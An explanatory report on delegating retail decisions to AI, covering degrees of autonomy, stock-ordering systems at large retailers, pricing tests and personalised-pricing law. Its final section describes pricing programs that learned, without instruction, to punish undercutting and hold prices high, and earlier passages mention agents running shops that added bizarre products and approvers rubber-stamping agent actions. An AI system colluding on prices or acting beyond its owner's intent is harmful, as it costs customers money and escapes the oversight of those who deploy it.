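# Delegating business decisions to AI: retail operations, customer service and strategy

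## What it means to hand a decision to AI

Delegating a business decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a computer system choose an action on a firm's behalf without a person approving each case. Supermarkets let software order stock, airlines let it set fares, and banks let it stop card payments that look fraudulent. The practice predates the current wave of AI. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) already treated stock reordering as a decision that a computer could make entirely, provided the firm knew its demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately. Systems built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate text, now also answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, and a few run whole shops.

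Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation involves not only splitting up a task but also transferring authority, and with it responsibility and accountability for the outcome. When a firm delegates to software, accountability is the hard part to transfer. Air Canada lost a case in 2024 in which it argued that a chatbot was responsible for its own actions after giving a passenger the wrong fare information. Ariño (2025), in *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business*, cites the case as a reminder that a company can delegate a decision and still be liable for the outcome.

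### The parts of a decision

A supermarket has to decide every evening how many strawberries to order for the next day. Its goal is to make money on fruit without leaving the shelf bare. It needs a prediction of how many punnets customers will buy, and judgment about how much an unsold punnet or a disappointed customer costs the business. A decision rule combines the two into a quantity, and the action is placing the order with the supplier. The next evening, someone can review the result by comparing sales with the forecast and the order.

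The line between prediction and judgment comes from three economists at the University of Toronto. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgment as the process of working out what each action would pay in each possible state of the world. In their notation a decision maker picks an action *x*, the uncertain state is *θ*, and the payoff is *u*(*x*, *θ*). A forecast, or signal, *s* changes the probabilities of the states to *F*(*θ*|*s*). The best action is the one that maximises

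∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ*|*s*),

which is the average payoff, weighted by how likely each state is after the forecast. Standard decision theory takes the function *u* as given. Agrawal and colleagues ask where it comes from, and assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering it.

An invented example shows how the order can change while the forecast stays the same. Suppose the supplier sells strawberries in crates of 20 punnets at $1 a punnet, the shop charges $2.50, and staff throw away any left at closing time. The forecast gives an even chance of selling 40 punnets or 60. Two crates make a profit of $60 either way. Three make $90 on a busy day and $40 on a quiet one, an average of $65, so the rule picks three. If the owner dislikes waste enough to count each discarded punnet as a further 75-cent loss, the quiet day is worth only $25, the average for three crates drops to $57.50,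 and the rule picks two.

A forecast is also of little use without judgment, which here means working out an action's payoff in each possible state of the world. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff may be higher or lower. Without judgment, they face the same odds of a high or low payoff from the risky action in every state, so predicting the state does not help them choose. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements, each raising the value of the other, at least as long as judgment is not too difficult.

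Judgment can also come in before there is any forecast. In *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) describe a home-security company that must choose whether to respond to an alarm by sending a guard, telephoning the owner or doing nothing. More than 97% of home alarms are false. Cameras that recognise the family and the dog would reduce false alarms, but some households would rather put up with them than have cameras all over the house. How much those households value privacy determines which data the prediction can use.

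A firm can hand some of these parts to AI and keep the rest. A supermarket chain might take its forecast from software and leave everything else to the store manager, or it might automate every step except the review. Goldfarb (2022) observes in *Power and Prediction* that AI separates prediction from the rest of the decision, and that this can change who has power over it. An experienced fruit buyer used to forecast demand and weigh up waste together in her head, and nobody else could easily take over just one of those tasks. Once the forecast comes from software, head office can set the cost of waste for every branch, and the buyer may have little left to decide.

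### Degrees of delegation

A firm also chooses how closely a person stays involved. Engineers have been grading this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, through the official levels of driving automation, to AI agents. Four levels of involvement are enough for most business decisions.

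| Degree | How the strawberry order goes out | If nobody looks that evening |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system suggests three crates and the manager places the order | No order |
| AI acts after approval | The system drafts the order and sends it once the manager approves | No order |
| AI acts unless vetoed | The system posts the order at 8 p.m. and sends it at 9 unless the manager stops it | The order goes out |
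| AI acts alone, with a later audit | The system sends the order and someone checks a sample at the end of the month | The order goes out |

When AI only advises or needs approval, a person still makes the choice, so the firm has delegated the forecasting and paperwork but kept the decision. When a person can only veto the AI's choice or audit it later, the firm has delegated the decision itself. A manager can stop an order under either approval or veto, but the two differ when the manager is too busy to review it. If the order needs approval, it isn't placed, which can leave a shelf empty, whereas under a veto it goes through without anyone having examined it.

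A manager who changes the system's order from three crates to two has *overridden* the system. If the system leaves an order for her to decide, perhaps because a heatwave has pushed the forecast outside its usual range, it has *escalated* the case.

Real systems mix degrees of delegation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent whose user is an approver works alone most of the time and contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve actions without checking them carefully. They also point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which of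 its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

How much to delegate depends a good deal on the task. Tomašev and colleagues single out how easily someone can verify the result and how easily someone can undo it, so deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider calls for tighter control than drafting the email. Speed also matters, and Ariño classes airline pricing as "autopilot" because nobody can approve prices that change in milliseconds. He also describes a chauffeur-driven car company that delegated dismissals to an algorithm and had to reinstate several drivers because its managers could not give reasons for sacking them. Ordering strawberries is easier to delegate, because the shop learns within a day whether the order was wrong and loses only a crate or so of fruit if it was.

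### Authority and autonomy

How much a system may decide is separate from how closely people watch it. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, use *authority* for the decisions an agent is allowed to make and *autonomy* for how independently it makes them. A program that can spend up to $200 a night reordering strawberries from one supplier, without a human check, has narrow authority and high autonomy. A system that handles prices, supplier contracts and staff rotas, but waits for human approval at every step, has wide authority and low autonomy. A firm worried about a system can reduce either its authority or its autonomy.

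An AI agent's autonomy doesn't have to rise with its ability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. Trumpler and colleagues simulated the beer distribution game, a supply-chain exercise in which each business orders from the next one up the chain, and found only a weak link between autonomy and costs. Businesses further up the chain did better with more autonomous agents, while those closer to the customer did worse. One simulated game is thin evidence, but it doesn't support the assumption that more autonomy brings better results.

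### Predictive models and AI agents

"AI" covers two kinds of system, and a firm would delegate to them in quite different ways. A predictive model only outputs a number, such as 48 punnets or a 3% chance that a payment is fraudulent. Someone at the firm has to write the rule that turns the number into an order or a blocked card. That rule is usually short, and anyone with access can read the assumptions in it about the cost of waste or of offending a customer.

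An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans steps towards it and carries them out through tools such as email, payment or ordering systems. An agent told to keep the fruit shelf full without too much waste might look up past sales, run a predictive model, write to the supplier about a late delivery and place the order. Trumpler and colleagues give the example of Pactum AI, which provides Walmart with agents that negotiate with a long tail of its suppliers.

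It is much harder to see where the judgment happens with an agent. The phrase "too much waste" gives no number, but the agent's strawberry order implies some price for a discarded punnet, whether or not anybody at the firm chose one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that agents interpret vague and under-specified instructions, which gives them more discretion over how they do the task. Wording can also leave the scope of a task unclear. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, give the example of a directive to review "all new and under-performing channels", which could mean channels that are both new and under-performing, or two separate lists. A manager who issues an instruction like that has delegated some judgment, probably without intending to.

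This challenges the older theory, in which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) assumed that only humans could exercise judgment, reasoning that AI at the time had no way to work out what people value beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. A language-model agent can at least guess what a shop owner would want and act on the guess. Their 2025 paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, assumes that AI tools replace skill in carrying out a task and may or may not complement judgment, depending on the type of tool. The owner's values remain the standard for the agent's guess, so an agent that throws away fruit the owner would have wanted to sell cheaply has made a mistake, however sensible its reasoning looks.

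### Operational, tactical and strategic decisions

A firm can write down more of some kinds of decision in advance than others. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called decisions *programmed* to the extent that they are repetitive and have a definite procedure, and *nonprogrammed* to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Gorry and Morton combined this distinction with three levels of management activity from the accounting scholar Robert Anthony, and most later writers use some version of those levels. In the summary by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, operational decisions are short-term and rely mainly on the firm's own data. Tactical decisions allocate resources over months, up to about two years. Strategic decisions concern the whole organisation over the long term and draw heavily on outside information. Tonight's strawberry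 order is operational, how much spare stock each branch should hold is tactical, and whether to keep selling fresh food at all is strategic, because it guides or constrains so many of the chain's other choices.

Simon thought of programmed and nonprogrammed decisions as the ends of a continuum, and for decades a decision's place on it roughly determined whether software could take it over. Gorry and Morton wrote that when no part of a problem had structure, a computer could only provide data and useful ways to display it. The person had to rely on what Simon called a general capacity for intelligent, adaptive action. Language-model agents have some of that capacity, so a firm can now delegate a decision without having a procedure for it, though the lack of one still makes the result hard to check. Gorry and Morton saw the same difficulty in appraising human strategic planning, because it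 is complex and rarely repeats itself.

### Formal and real authority

Suppose a store manager has to approve 300 proposed orders in the ten minutes before closing, which gives her two seconds for each. She can change any of them, but she approves them all.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, supply the vocabulary for her position. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and she has it. *Real authority* is effective control over what the firm decides, and on most evenings she has almost none. Her signature need not be a sign of laziness. A superior can always reverse a proposal, Aghion and Tirole reason, but will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, because a superior who intervenes without information risks picking something worse. Overload pushes the same way, by leaving too little time to learn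 about each case. (How hard people work at informing themselves depends in turn on who has the final say.)

Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates with their own careers and private interests, so the comparison with software is not exact. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although a badly specified objective can also lead a system away from what its owner wanted. So some of the real authority over the manager's strawberries probably belongs to other people, such as the analyst at head office who set the cost of waste or the vendor who chose the default. This shop's AI is supposed to act only after approval, but in practice it acts alone and without the audit.

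A firm deciding what to delegate to AI has to ask which decisions AI makes well enough and which it should have the power to make. Evidence about results can do much to answer the first question, but it cannot settle the second by itself, because the firm may have reasons to keep a decision that AI would make well, and may already have handed over a decision it believes it still makes.

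## Ordering stock from a forecast

Firms have gone further in delegating stock ordering to AI than in delegating most other decisions. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a single AI system was setting the order quantity for every product that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba owns and sells on its Tmall platform, which amounts to more than a million product-warehouse pairs.

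### From the till to the delivery

Take a shop's daily order for a chilled sandwich. The software starts with past sales in that shop, together with facts such as the day of the week and any promotion that is coming up. From these a model produces a forecast distribution, which gives a probability for each level of demand instead of a single best guess. It might put average demand tomorrow at 100, with about two chances in three of a figure between 80 and 120. A decision rule picks a target level of stock from that distribution. The software then works out the order:

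order = target − (stock on hand + stock on its way),

or zero if the shop already has enough. The supplier receives the order overnight and delivers in the morning.

Most goods take longer to arrive. Alibaba typically reviews each product every four or seven days and waits five or seven days for delivery, so a target has to cover demand until the next order arrives, which may be nearly two weeks away. The subtraction also relies on an accurate stock record. If the record still includes 20 stolen bottles of shampoo, the software may order nothing while the shelf stays empty.

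Many retailers forecast demand first, then use a separate rule to decide how much to order. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ORPR* that this rule can magnify small errors in the forecast. Their system at the Chinese retailer JD.com and Alibaba's system both use a neural network that takes in the data and outputs an order. Both rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out orders in a simulation built from past demand and learns to favour those that score well.

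Programs of this kind have often disappointed because they make counterintuitive decisions and need constant tuning, according to Columbia Business School. Alibaba addressed this by building some traditional inventory theory into the network. The network has to calculate a target from recent sales, long-run sales and two demand forecasts, and the system then subtracts existing stock from that target. This helps it avoid mistakes such as placing a large order when the warehouse is already full. When Xie and colleagues tested the network on later data, the share of days out of stock was about 10 percentage points higher without this structure, and each item was held about six days longer.

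### The newsvendor rule

The textbook way to choose the target is the newsvendor rule. Its name comes from the newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The rule needs a *shortage cost*, which is what the shop loses when a customer wants an item it doesn't have, and a *surplus cost*, which is what it loses on an item left over. The shop should order up to the demand level whose cumulative probability (the chance that demand turns out at or below that level) equals

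shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Adding a sandwich to the order saves the shortage cost if someone wants it and incurs the surplus cost if nobody does. Each additional sandwich is less likely to sell than the last, so the shop should keep adding them until the expected saving falls to the expected surplus cost, which happens at the ratio above.

Suppose the sandwich sells for $4.00, costs the shop $1.50 and is worthless at closing time. A missed sale loses $2.50 of profit and a leftover loses $1.50, so the ratio is 2.50/4.00, or 0.625. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, there is a 62.5% chance that demand will be about 106 or less, so the shop orders 106. It orders more than the average demand because a missed sale costs more than a wasted sandwich.

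Even the best order will usually be wrong. On an average day this shop throws away nearly 12 sandwiches and misses about five sales, which together cost it about $30. (With perfect foresight it would make $250 a day.) For normal demand, the expected cost of mismatch at the best order is

(shortage cost + surplus cost) × *σ* × *φ*(*z*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation, *z* is how many standard deviations the order lies above the mean, and *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. Here that gives 4.00 × 20 × 0.379, or about $30. The cost is proportional to *σ*, so a better forecast that halves the standard deviation also halves the cost, to about $15. The order itself hardly moves, falling from 106 to 103.

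A change of values moves the order much more. Suppose the owner thinks that a customer who finds an empty shelf may take future business elsewhere, and values that lost goodwill at $3.50 per customer. The shortage cost rises to $6.00, the ratio to 0.8 and the order to about 117. The shop now runs out on one day in five instead of three in eight, but throws away about 19 sandwiches a day. The forecast is unchanged, and the order rose because of the value the owner chose for goodwill. Leaving goodwill out would also have been a choice, to value it at zero.

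The rule gives quite different answers for goods that don't spoil. If a bottle of shampoo goes unsold, the shop pays only to hold it for longer, so the ratio is close to 1 and the shop should seldom run out.

Large retailers face the same difficulty over goodwill. JD.com keeps a figure for the loss from a stockout on each product. Alibaba found shortage and surplus costs too hard to measure, so it scores its system on how often products run out and how long stock sits in the warehouse, both of which it can observe. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each measure. In one set of tests, Xie and colleagues treated a 1% cut in the stockout rate as worth about two fewer days in the warehouse. Alibaba's automated orders depend on that weighting much as the sandwich order depends on the $3.50.

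### Where forecasts fail

A till records sales, which understate demand when the shop sells out. The shop that stocks 106 sandwiches will record average sales of about 95, although average demand is 100. Its records will also show less variation than there is in demand, because sales stop at 106 whether 107 people wanted a sandwich or 150. Software that treated sales as demand would underestimate both the average and the spread. Under the newsvendor rule (with no allowance for goodwill), it would cut the next order to about 99. The shop would then sell out on more than half of all days and record even less of its demand, so the following order would be lower again.

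Retailers correct for this by estimating the sales they missed. Alibaba records what time of day a product ran out and extrapolates. The fashion system described in *An intelligent fashion replenishment system based on data analytics and experts judgement* (2019) simply multiplies a week's sales by 7/(7 − days out of stock). If a shop sold ten coats in five days and then had none for two, the formula would estimate demand at 14. This assumes that the missing days would have been like the others, which is doubtful if they were a weekend. Nobody can check the estimate directly. Zhao and colleagues left stockout losses out of the results of their field trial at JD.com because they couldn't observe what customers would have bought.

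Promotions are hard to forecast because sales at full price are a poor guide to sales at half price. Forecasts can also be too high afterwards if the software treats the surge as a lasting rise. Software can allow for a promotion if it has the details in advance, and Alibaba's takes upcoming promotions as an input. A promotion may also change the firm's priorities as well as its forecast. Zhao and colleagues let experts adjust their system for big sales events so that it puts more weight on staying in stock.

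A new product has no sales history, so software has to forecast its demand from sales of similar products. That works better for a new flavour of crisps than for this season's dress. The chain in the fashion study replaces its range twice a year, with about 1,300 products in each collection. Slow sellers are nearly as hard to forecast because they generate little data. Alibaba used to train separate models for different groups of products, and had trouble applying what a model learned from bestsellers to other products.

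### Results at large retailers

Stock levels rise and fall with the season and the economy, so the most useful evidence compares automated ordering with another method over the same period. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at Amazon in which a learned system handled the ordering for 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The learned system held about 12% less stock than the control group's system, with no statistically significant change in revenue.

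The JD.com trial covered 331 snack products in September 2025, each matched with similar products that stayed on the company's existing software. Stock of the trial products turned over 5.27 days faster, and they were available 2.29% more of the time. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups a year earlier, these gains fell to 4.07 days and 0.47%, so most of the apparent improvement in availability had come from differences between the products. Holding costs rose by 3.7% over the year for the trial products and by 22.05% for the matched products. Managers chose the trial products, favouring those where staff rarely intervened, so the result may not apply to products that need more attention.

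Gains at Alibaba shrank as the system spread. In July 2024 the company piloted it on a tenth of imported products, which turned over 9.53 days faster than the rest and had a stockout rate 0.83% lower. Alibaba had picked these products because they were doing badly, so some of them would probably have improved anyway. In April 2025 the company extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Xie and colleagues simulated what the old software would have done that month and estimated that the new system moved imports one day faster and domestic goods two days faster, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimated that this saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, a small percentage of the stock's assumed value of 5 billion yuan.

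These trials compared new software with old, so they don't show whether software orders better than people. An earlier comparison at Alibaba tested that. Buyers there had been free to ignore the algorithm's recommendations. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. human buyers*, made its orders final and found that the algorithm reduced both stockouts and stock levels. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* adds that the algorithm did best on goods that seldom sold but took up a lot of buyers' time, such as toilet brushes. Buyers had each managed up to thousands of products, and that number fell by 70%. Products with frequent promotions and price changes still needed people to coordinate the orders with marketing.

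Smaller shops can benefit from much simpler software. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) gave some branches of a chain an ordering system based on a moving average of sales and left the other branches unchanged. Service levels, a measure of how well a shop meets demand from stock, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Managers could still adjust the orders, so the results reflect the combined work of people and software.

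The evidence is weaker for fresh food, which is thrown away if a store orders too much. Pacific Coast Collaborative (2022) reported that AI pilots at two grocery chains reduced stock losses and more than paid for themselves, with measurable benefits after as little as eight weeks. It also listed seasonality among the main difficulties, and eight weeks is a short time to separate the software's effect from that of the season.

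### A budget for each shop

The fashion study tested a way of using store managers' knowledge without leaving the whole order to them. The company was an Italian chain of about 100 shops, where clothes sold for an average of €150. Each shop stocked only a few pieces of each item, so sending a coat to the wrong town could easily lose a sale. Head office's software had been allocating stock automatically, on the assumption that shops differed mainly in how much they sold. If managers had been free to request what they liked, they might have asked for too much, as managers tend to do when they expect to receive only part of an order.

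The new system gave each shop a budget to discourage that. The budget was the expected value of the shop's sales over the coming weeks, plus a 20% safety margin, minus the value of its current stock. In the paper's example, a shop expects to sell €1,550 of goods and holds €1,300, so its budget is 1.2 × 1,550 − 1,300, or €560. A further adjustment balanced the budgets across the chain. The system also recommended which pieces to order and which to give up. The manager could change most of the list within a set time, spending the budget on new pieces and adding to it by giving up ones that weren't selling. If she made no changes, the recommendations took effect.

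A central program then shared out the stock to maximise expected profit. It estimated demand by giving equal weight to the managers' requests and a statistical forecast. It never sent a shop more than its manager had asked for. Pieces could go directly from one shop to another. Head office kept control of the safety margin and the profit calculation, while managers contributed what they knew about local customers.

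In a 13-week pilot in 2016, the chain compared 18 shops using the system with 46 that kept the old one. The estimated gain in revenue was 16%. By the last week, the pilot shops had sold 58% of the pieces sent to them, compared with 53% in the others. The managers' contribution is hard to isolate because the pilot introduced the budgets, the transfers between shops and the managers' edits at the same time. The median share of pieces that managers changed was 4%, although some changed as many as a third. A few edits could still matter if managers made them where the software was most wrong, but the pilot didn't test that separately.

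### What retailers automated in 2026

Some retailers now let software place most of their orders without approval. The delivery company DoorDash has automated 90% of purchasing for its DashMart convenience stores, according to *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). Software from the startup Atomic places daily orders across hundreds of locations, and employees handle the exceptions it flags. *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that forecasting, replenishment and pricing run autonomously at Apparel Group, across 85 brands and 2,500 stores.

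Other companies are less far along. Experts interviewed in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* (Wells, 2026) advised grocers to use technology partners for their immediate problems while preparing for AI agents to run operations later. On earnings calls covered in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (Gross, 2026), executives from Gap, Dollar General, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's spoke of predictive models and agents together, but the two are different, and much automated ordering needs only a forecast and a rule, with no language model.

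These reports are better evidence of how much firms have delegated than of how well the delegation works. The share of orders that software places can also be misleading, because the few orders people still place may be the largest or the hardest.

### Independent errors and shared ones

As with the strawberries, ordering mistakes cost little and are soon noticed. Ordering also suits delegation because it involves so many decisions. Alibaba's system makes a new decision about each product at each warehouse every few days, far more than buyers could review, and each decision produces data for further training. Ordering software can order the wrong number of sandwiches, but it can't add a bizarre product to the range, as some AI agents running shops have done.

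A shock takes away some of these advantages. Alibaba aims to retrain its system about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which in ordinary times include nothing like a lockdown. Xie and colleagues also train the system as if delivery times were fixed, and warn that it may not keep enough stock if those times become highly random.

People don't necessarily do better in a crisis, though. During the pandemic, Alibaba's human buyers placed larger orders than the algorithm but still ran out more often. Large orders take longer to arrive when every retailer wants stock at once, and suppliers may deliver only part of them. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gave Chicago Booth the example of an order twice the normal size that takes 30% longer to arrive, with 20% less of it filled. The algorithm allowed for these delays and shortfalls, and the buyers apparently didn't. A person adds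 most when she knows something that isn't in the model's data, such as a supplier's private warning about a factory closure. Some shocks also come with notice, and Garland (2026) reports in *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* that Walmart uses technology to work out how to reroute or position stock before severe weather arrives.

A more serious risk of delegation is that every shop makes the same error at once, which can happen in an ordinary week. In a chain of 1,000 shops like the one selling sandwiches, if demand varies independently from shop to shop, the ups and downs largely cancel, and the chain's total has a standard deviation of only about 630 on an average of 100,000. But if a wrong date in the promotions calendar makes the software order 20 too many sandwiches for every shop, the errors add up and the chain buys 20,000 extra that morning. An extra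 20 is within a shop's normal daily variation, so a check that flags unusual orders shop by shop could miss the problem entirely, and somebody has to watch the chain's total as well.

Putting every shop on one system also makes its errors harder to measure. After the 2025 rollout, Alibaba had too few products left on the old software for a proper comparison, so Xie and colleagues had to simulate one. A chain can avoid this by leaving a few randomly chosen shops on the old rule, if it is willing to accept slightly worse orders there.

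## Setting prices and flagging suspect customers

Stock ordering is an easy case for the view that operational decisions are safe to delegate, because a shop that orders too many sandwiches pays for them itself and finds out within a day. Setting prices and spotting thieves are also operational decisions, but they directly affect customers. A mistake can harm someone who had no say in the system and may never learn about the error.

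### From price sensitivity to a price

A pricing system needs to estimate how many sales the shop will lose if it charges more. Economists measure this with *price elasticity*, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is constant and greater than 1, and rivals don't react, the most profitable price is

price = cost × *e*/(*e* − 1).

If the shop raises its price by 1%, it earns an extra 1% of the price on each item it still sells but loses the whole margin on *e*% of its sales. The gain and loss balance when the price equals *e* × (price − cost), which rearranges to the rule above. For an airline seat, the main cost is the fare a later passenger might have paid, so the cost changes as the flight fills up.

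Suppose a bag of coffee costs a shop $6. If the pricing software estimates an elasticity of 3, it will charge $9, and if it estimates 2.5, it will charge $10. If it estimates 2.5 when the true elasticity is 3, the shop sells 73 bags at $10 instead of 100 at $9, and its profit falls from $300 to about $292. The shop loses less than 3% of its profit, but the customers who still buy pay 11% more. Profit changes very little near the most profitable price, so a firm that judges the software by profit alone could easily miss a mistake like this.

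Past sales are a poor guide to elasticity because shops don't set prices at random. A florist charges more just before Mother's Day and also sells more, so software trained on those records might predict that higher prices increase sales. A shop can avoid this problem by randomly showing half its customers a price of $9 and the other half $10. If it sells 100 bags at $9 and 73 at $10, the estimated elasticity is log(100/73)/log(10/9), or about 3. With so few sales, the margin of error is nearly 3 in either direction. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 3,400 sales at the lower price, which is more than one shop is likely to make in a short test, but a large platform could easily make that many.

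The rule also leaves out anything the firm cares about besides today's profit. A firm can add limits, such as a ceiling on the price of infant formula, and in many shops a manager can still reject a recommended price.

### Instacart's price tests

The American grocery-delivery platform Instacart ran random tests of this kind. It bought the pricing-software company Eversight in 2022 and advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%, according to *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. Instacart told retailers that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment and that each shopper saw negligible changes.

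In September 2025 the researchers asked volunteers to fill Instacart carts with the same 18 to 20 items, from the same shop at the same time, and to send in screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent data complete enough to analyse. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Some shoppers saw the same sale price for a bottle of ketchup but different "original" prices, which made the discount look bigger to some than to others.

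The total price of the basket varied by about 7%, which Groundwork Collaborative calculated could cost a household of four around $1,200 a year. That figure is probably too high for most households, because it compares always paying the highest total with always paying the lowest. Instacart said that it assigned customers to tests at random, by product category and location, so a family might pay more for eggs and less for crackers. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. Their results fit an experiment on all customers better than a system that targeted people willing to pay more.

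It was also unclear who set the prices. Instacart said its retail partners controlled them, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't dictate prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. The company admitted that the tests had left some people "questioning the prices they see on Instacart" (Fortune, 2025). Quartz reported that Instacart also promised that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. The tests may have measured elasticity well, but a short test can't measure how customers will react when they find out about it, and in this case that reaction led Instacart to end the tests.

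### Personalised prices and US law

WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) defines personalised pricing as using an individual's personal data to set prices or make special offers. To apply the markup rule this way, the seller estimates a separate elasticity for each customer. Someone whose browsing history suggests an elasticity of 2.5 is offered coffee at $10, while a more price-sensitive customer is offered it at $9. Critics call this surveillance pricing.

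Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that many people believe grocers, airlines and ride-hailing firms use surveillance pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited. New York City's council cited a whistleblower's claim that one ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a California lawsuit alleging that it showed customers lower prices in the car park than in the shop.

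New Jersey has banned surveillance pricing for groceries, whether shops collect the data online or through cameras and sensors, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also put a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels.

| Place | Position in mid-November 2026 |
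|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general ban; a proposed policy would treat undisclosed personalised pricing as potentially unlawful |
| New York State | Sellers must disclose the practice; a ban passed in June still needs the governor's signature |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries, signed in July |
| Connecticut and Maryland | Bans on the books |
| Seattle | Ban signed in October |
| New York City | Council approved a ban by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation |

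New York City's bill exempts loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as students and veterans, provided they are legitimate and transparent. Taking $1 off a $10 bag of coffee for students has the same effect as pricing the bag at $9 and charging everyone else $1 more, so the exemption depends largely on whether customers can see the rule. New York State's existing law requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", but Groundwork Collaborative points out that this doesn't tell shoppers which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down as a result.

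The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, also proposed a policy in August that would require sellers to disclose personalised pricing and the types of data behind it. Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency lacks the authority to ban the practice in all circumstances.

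In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain within 45 days how they set prices. The agency had questioned consultancies and software vendors in an earlier study, but said it learned nothing from them about actual pricing decisions (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe airlines, gig worker firms over personalized pricing and pay*). Neither study has yet shown the public how often firms charge people different prices.

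### When the rival also uses an algorithm

The markup rule assumes that rivals leave their prices alone, but a rival's software may respond to a price cut within minutes. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each makes €500 a day when both charge high prices and €300 when both charge low ones. A station that undercuts the other makes €800 a day until the other follows. If the other takes a day to follow, undercutting brings in an extra €300 before the price war starts. If it takes an hour, the gain is €12.50, so neither station has much reason to try. Prices can then stay high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

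Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn to do this by itself. They put two pricing programs in a simulated market, with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. Each used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. At first it tries many prices at random, and over time it settles on those with the highest estimates. The researchers measured the outcome as

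(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both would. It typically came out between 0.7 and 0.9.

The programs had learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices then climbed back over the next few rounds. High prices alone would not have shown this, because the programs could have simply failed to learn how to compete. The measure fell from about 0.85 with two sellers to 0.56 with four.

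The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which at one price a day is more than 2,300 years. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but the simulated rival might behave quite differently from the real one. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes, in a review of this literature, that the stability of the high prices also depends on the timing of moves and on what sellers can observe. It also cites evidence that repricing software is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is already between programs.

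The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. In the 2020 version of their paper, margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby and didn't rise at those without any. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and not at all if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

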